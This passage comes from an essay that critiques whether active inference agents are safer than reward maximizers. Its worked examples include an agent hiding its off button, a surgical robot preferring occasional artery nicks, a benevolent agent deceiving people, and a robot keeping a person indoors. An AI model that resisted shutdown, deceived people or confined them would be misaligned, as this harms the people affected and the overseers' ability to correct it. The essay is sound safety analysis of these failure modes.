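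It is also unclear whether the risk term makes the active inference agent choose the cue. If we treat the payoffs as log preferences, a top arm has an even chance of 1,000 or -1,000, which averages zero, the same as the cue. The agent is equally unsure which top arm pays whether it picks a top arm or the cue, so the KL divergence is the same too. The paper concedes that the other two agents would behave exactly like the active inference agent after two small changes to the rewards, charging $1 for the middle and counting the loss as $1,001. It objects that nobody can say whether the loss should count as $1,001 or $1,005, and that tuning rewards by hand is impractical in complicated environments. But someone who writes a preference prior also has to decide how improbable to make the loss.

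The KL divergence does penalize outcomes that the prior makes very improbable, and Da Costa and colleagues rely on this in their roadmap. How much protection it gives depends on the numbers. Suppose a prior gives 0.6 to finishing a job quickly, 0.4 to finishing it slowly and one in a billion to a catastrophe. The slow method is completely safe. The fast method has a 1% chance of catastrophe. The slow method scores 0.92, and the fast one scores

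0.99 × ln(0.99/0.6) + 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.000000001) = 0.66

Lower scores are better, so the agent chooses the fast method despite its 1% risk of catastrophe. It would choose the slow method only if its preferences gave catastrophe a probability below about 5 × 10⁻²¹. Setting that probability to zero would rule out the fast method, but it would also give every plan with any chance of catastrophe the same infinitely bad score, so the agent could no longer rank those plans.

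Avoiding ambiguity has its own drawbacks. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* compares it to searching for lost keys at night under the streetlight because that is where you can see clearly. A security robot with the same bias would patrol the well-lit corridors and neglect the dark ones. The VERSES white paper gives switching on the light in a dark room as an example of resolving ambiguity. But if the room is so dark that it looks the same whatever is in it, the observation is certain in every state of the world, so its ambiguity in the technical sense is zero.

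### Matching preferences instead of maximizing reward

People often fear that reward maximizers will never have enough. An agent that matches a distribution has nothing left to improve once its outcomes have the preferred frequencies. This is one of the more promising differences, and it is presumably part of why the VERSES white paper recommends satisfying many constraints.

Unfortunately, the agent also tries to match the improbable part of the distribution. Suppose that a surgical robot's prior assigns a probability of 0.99 to a clean cut and 0.01 to nicking an artery, because the designer wanted to allow for accidents. Always cutting cleanly has a KL divergence of 0.01 from this prior, while nicking one artery in a hundred has a divergence of zero, so the robot slightly prefers the occasional nick.

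The designer can make nicks rarer by sharpening the prior. *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs* (Wei, 2024) describes how to do this with a parameter λ that multiplies the reward before the designer converts it into probabilities. Doubling λ squares the ratio between the surgical robot's two probabilities, from 99:1 to 9,801:1, so the robot aims for about one nick in ten thousand cuts. As λ grows without limit, the agent becomes a pure reward maximizer. Raising λ therefore makes the surgery safer but also reduces the difference between the agent and a reward maximizer, which was supposed to make the agent safe.

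### Reading the agent's preferences

Explicit preferences seem to be an advantage. If the prior of the agent with the off switch is a short table, an auditor can find the 0.01 next to "off" before anyone turns the agent on. She still has to work out how that number would affect the agent's behavior, and it may not look alarming. In the example where the button depends on the operator, the designer could have read every entry in the agent's prior and still not foreseen that the agent would hide the button.

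The advantage over reinforcement learning is also smaller than the phrase "black boxes" suggests. The designer of a reward maximizer usually writes down its reward function too. The learned policy is the part that is hard to read, and an agent that plans with an explicit model avoids much of this problem whether its goal is a reward or a preference prior.

These agents may not stay legible as they grow. In their roadmap, Da Costa and colleagues suggest using neural networks to speed up some of the agent's inferences, but warn that using them for the more complicated dynamics in its model would probably make the model harder to interpret. They also allow agents to learn their preferences from data, so an auditor who had approved an agent's prior would need to check it again as the agent learned.

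### Does active inference make goals easier to specify?

In *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (2020), Da Costa, Sajid and others worked out when active inference agents also maximize reward. Their result needs exact inference, known rules for how actions change the world, and preferences sharpened until only the best outcomes count. Under these conditions, a standard active inference agent maximizes reward if it plans one step ahead, but not if it plans further. A "sophisticated" version, which considers what it would believe at each step of a plan, maximizes reward over any finite number of steps. They expect this version to do far better than the standard one on most tasks with a reward, although its inferences are only approximate in practice.

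So under these conditions, the version of active inference that earns the most reward is a reward maximizer. If the reward leaves out something people care about, this agent will ignore it too.

Wei, of VERSES, studies agents that fall short of this limit. He compares the best possible reward maximizer, which accounts for everything it will learn while carrying out its plan, with a simpler planner that ignores future observations. The standard active inference agent also plans this simpler way, but information gain gives it a separate reason to visit a cue. Wei argues that this partly makes up for the simpler planning.

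He proves upper limits on how much reward each of the simpler agents can lose compared with the best one. The part of the limit that comes from ignoring future observations shrinks by a fraction

(1 - γ) / (γ × largest reward)

when the agent values information. Here γ is the discount factor, which determines how much the agent cares about later rewards. If γ is 0.9 and the largest reward is 10, the reduction is about 1%. These are worst-case limits, so the actual benefit could be much larger, and the proof also assumes that the agents expect to gain at least 2 nats of information from every action they take. If Wei is right, then information gain is partly a substitute for better planning. That would help an agent pursue its goal, whether or not it is a good one.

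His analysis also shows that goals can be harder to specify in one respect. Doubling every reward doesn't change how an ordinary reward maximizer behaves, but it changes the balance between preferences and information for an active inference agent. Suppose that an agent can either deliver a parcel, which is worth 0.5 more than leaving it in the van, or look into an unfamiliar building, which would bring 0.69 nats of information. It looks into the building. If the designer doubles the rewards, delivery is worth 1.0 more, so the agent delivers the parcel instead. Wei says that the rewards must be large enough to keep the agent from becoming "distracted". The size needed depends on how the best possible agent would behave, which the designer usually doesn't know in advance.

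Torresan and colleagues report that how to specify preferences has received "hardly any attention". In many studies that use standard reinforcement learning tasks, researchers make the task's reward signal the preferred observation. The agent then has the same goal a reinforcement learning agent would have, including any flaws in that goal.

The roadmap's alternative is to let the agent learn its goals from people by inferring their models. The designer wouldn't have to write everything down, but the agent would need to know which parts of a person's model are preferences. The woman who expected to drink too much, for example, was forecasting something she didn't want. Da Costa and colleagues say that in active inference "expectations are preferences". A robot that took this literally would treat her forecast as a preference and give her more to drink.

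Their definition of harm raises another difficulty. Suppose a person had the same expectations as the agent that disliked the dark and had four places to go. Her average surprise would be lowest if she never left home, so a robot that simply minimized her harm would keep her indoors. The robot could also reduce her harm by changing what she expects, and Da Costa and colleagues accept that a benevolent agent might deceive people to improve their well-being.

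Their own version of the First Law is better than this. The robot acts to make the distribution of her harm match a preferred one, and they suggest one in which probability falls exponentially as harm rises. Suppose the robot can arrange where she spends her time. If the preferred probability is proportional to exp(-harm), the result matches her own expectations exactly, so she goes out as usual. If a more protective designer makes it proportional to exp(-10 × harm), the robot keeps her at home for all but about nine minutes a day.
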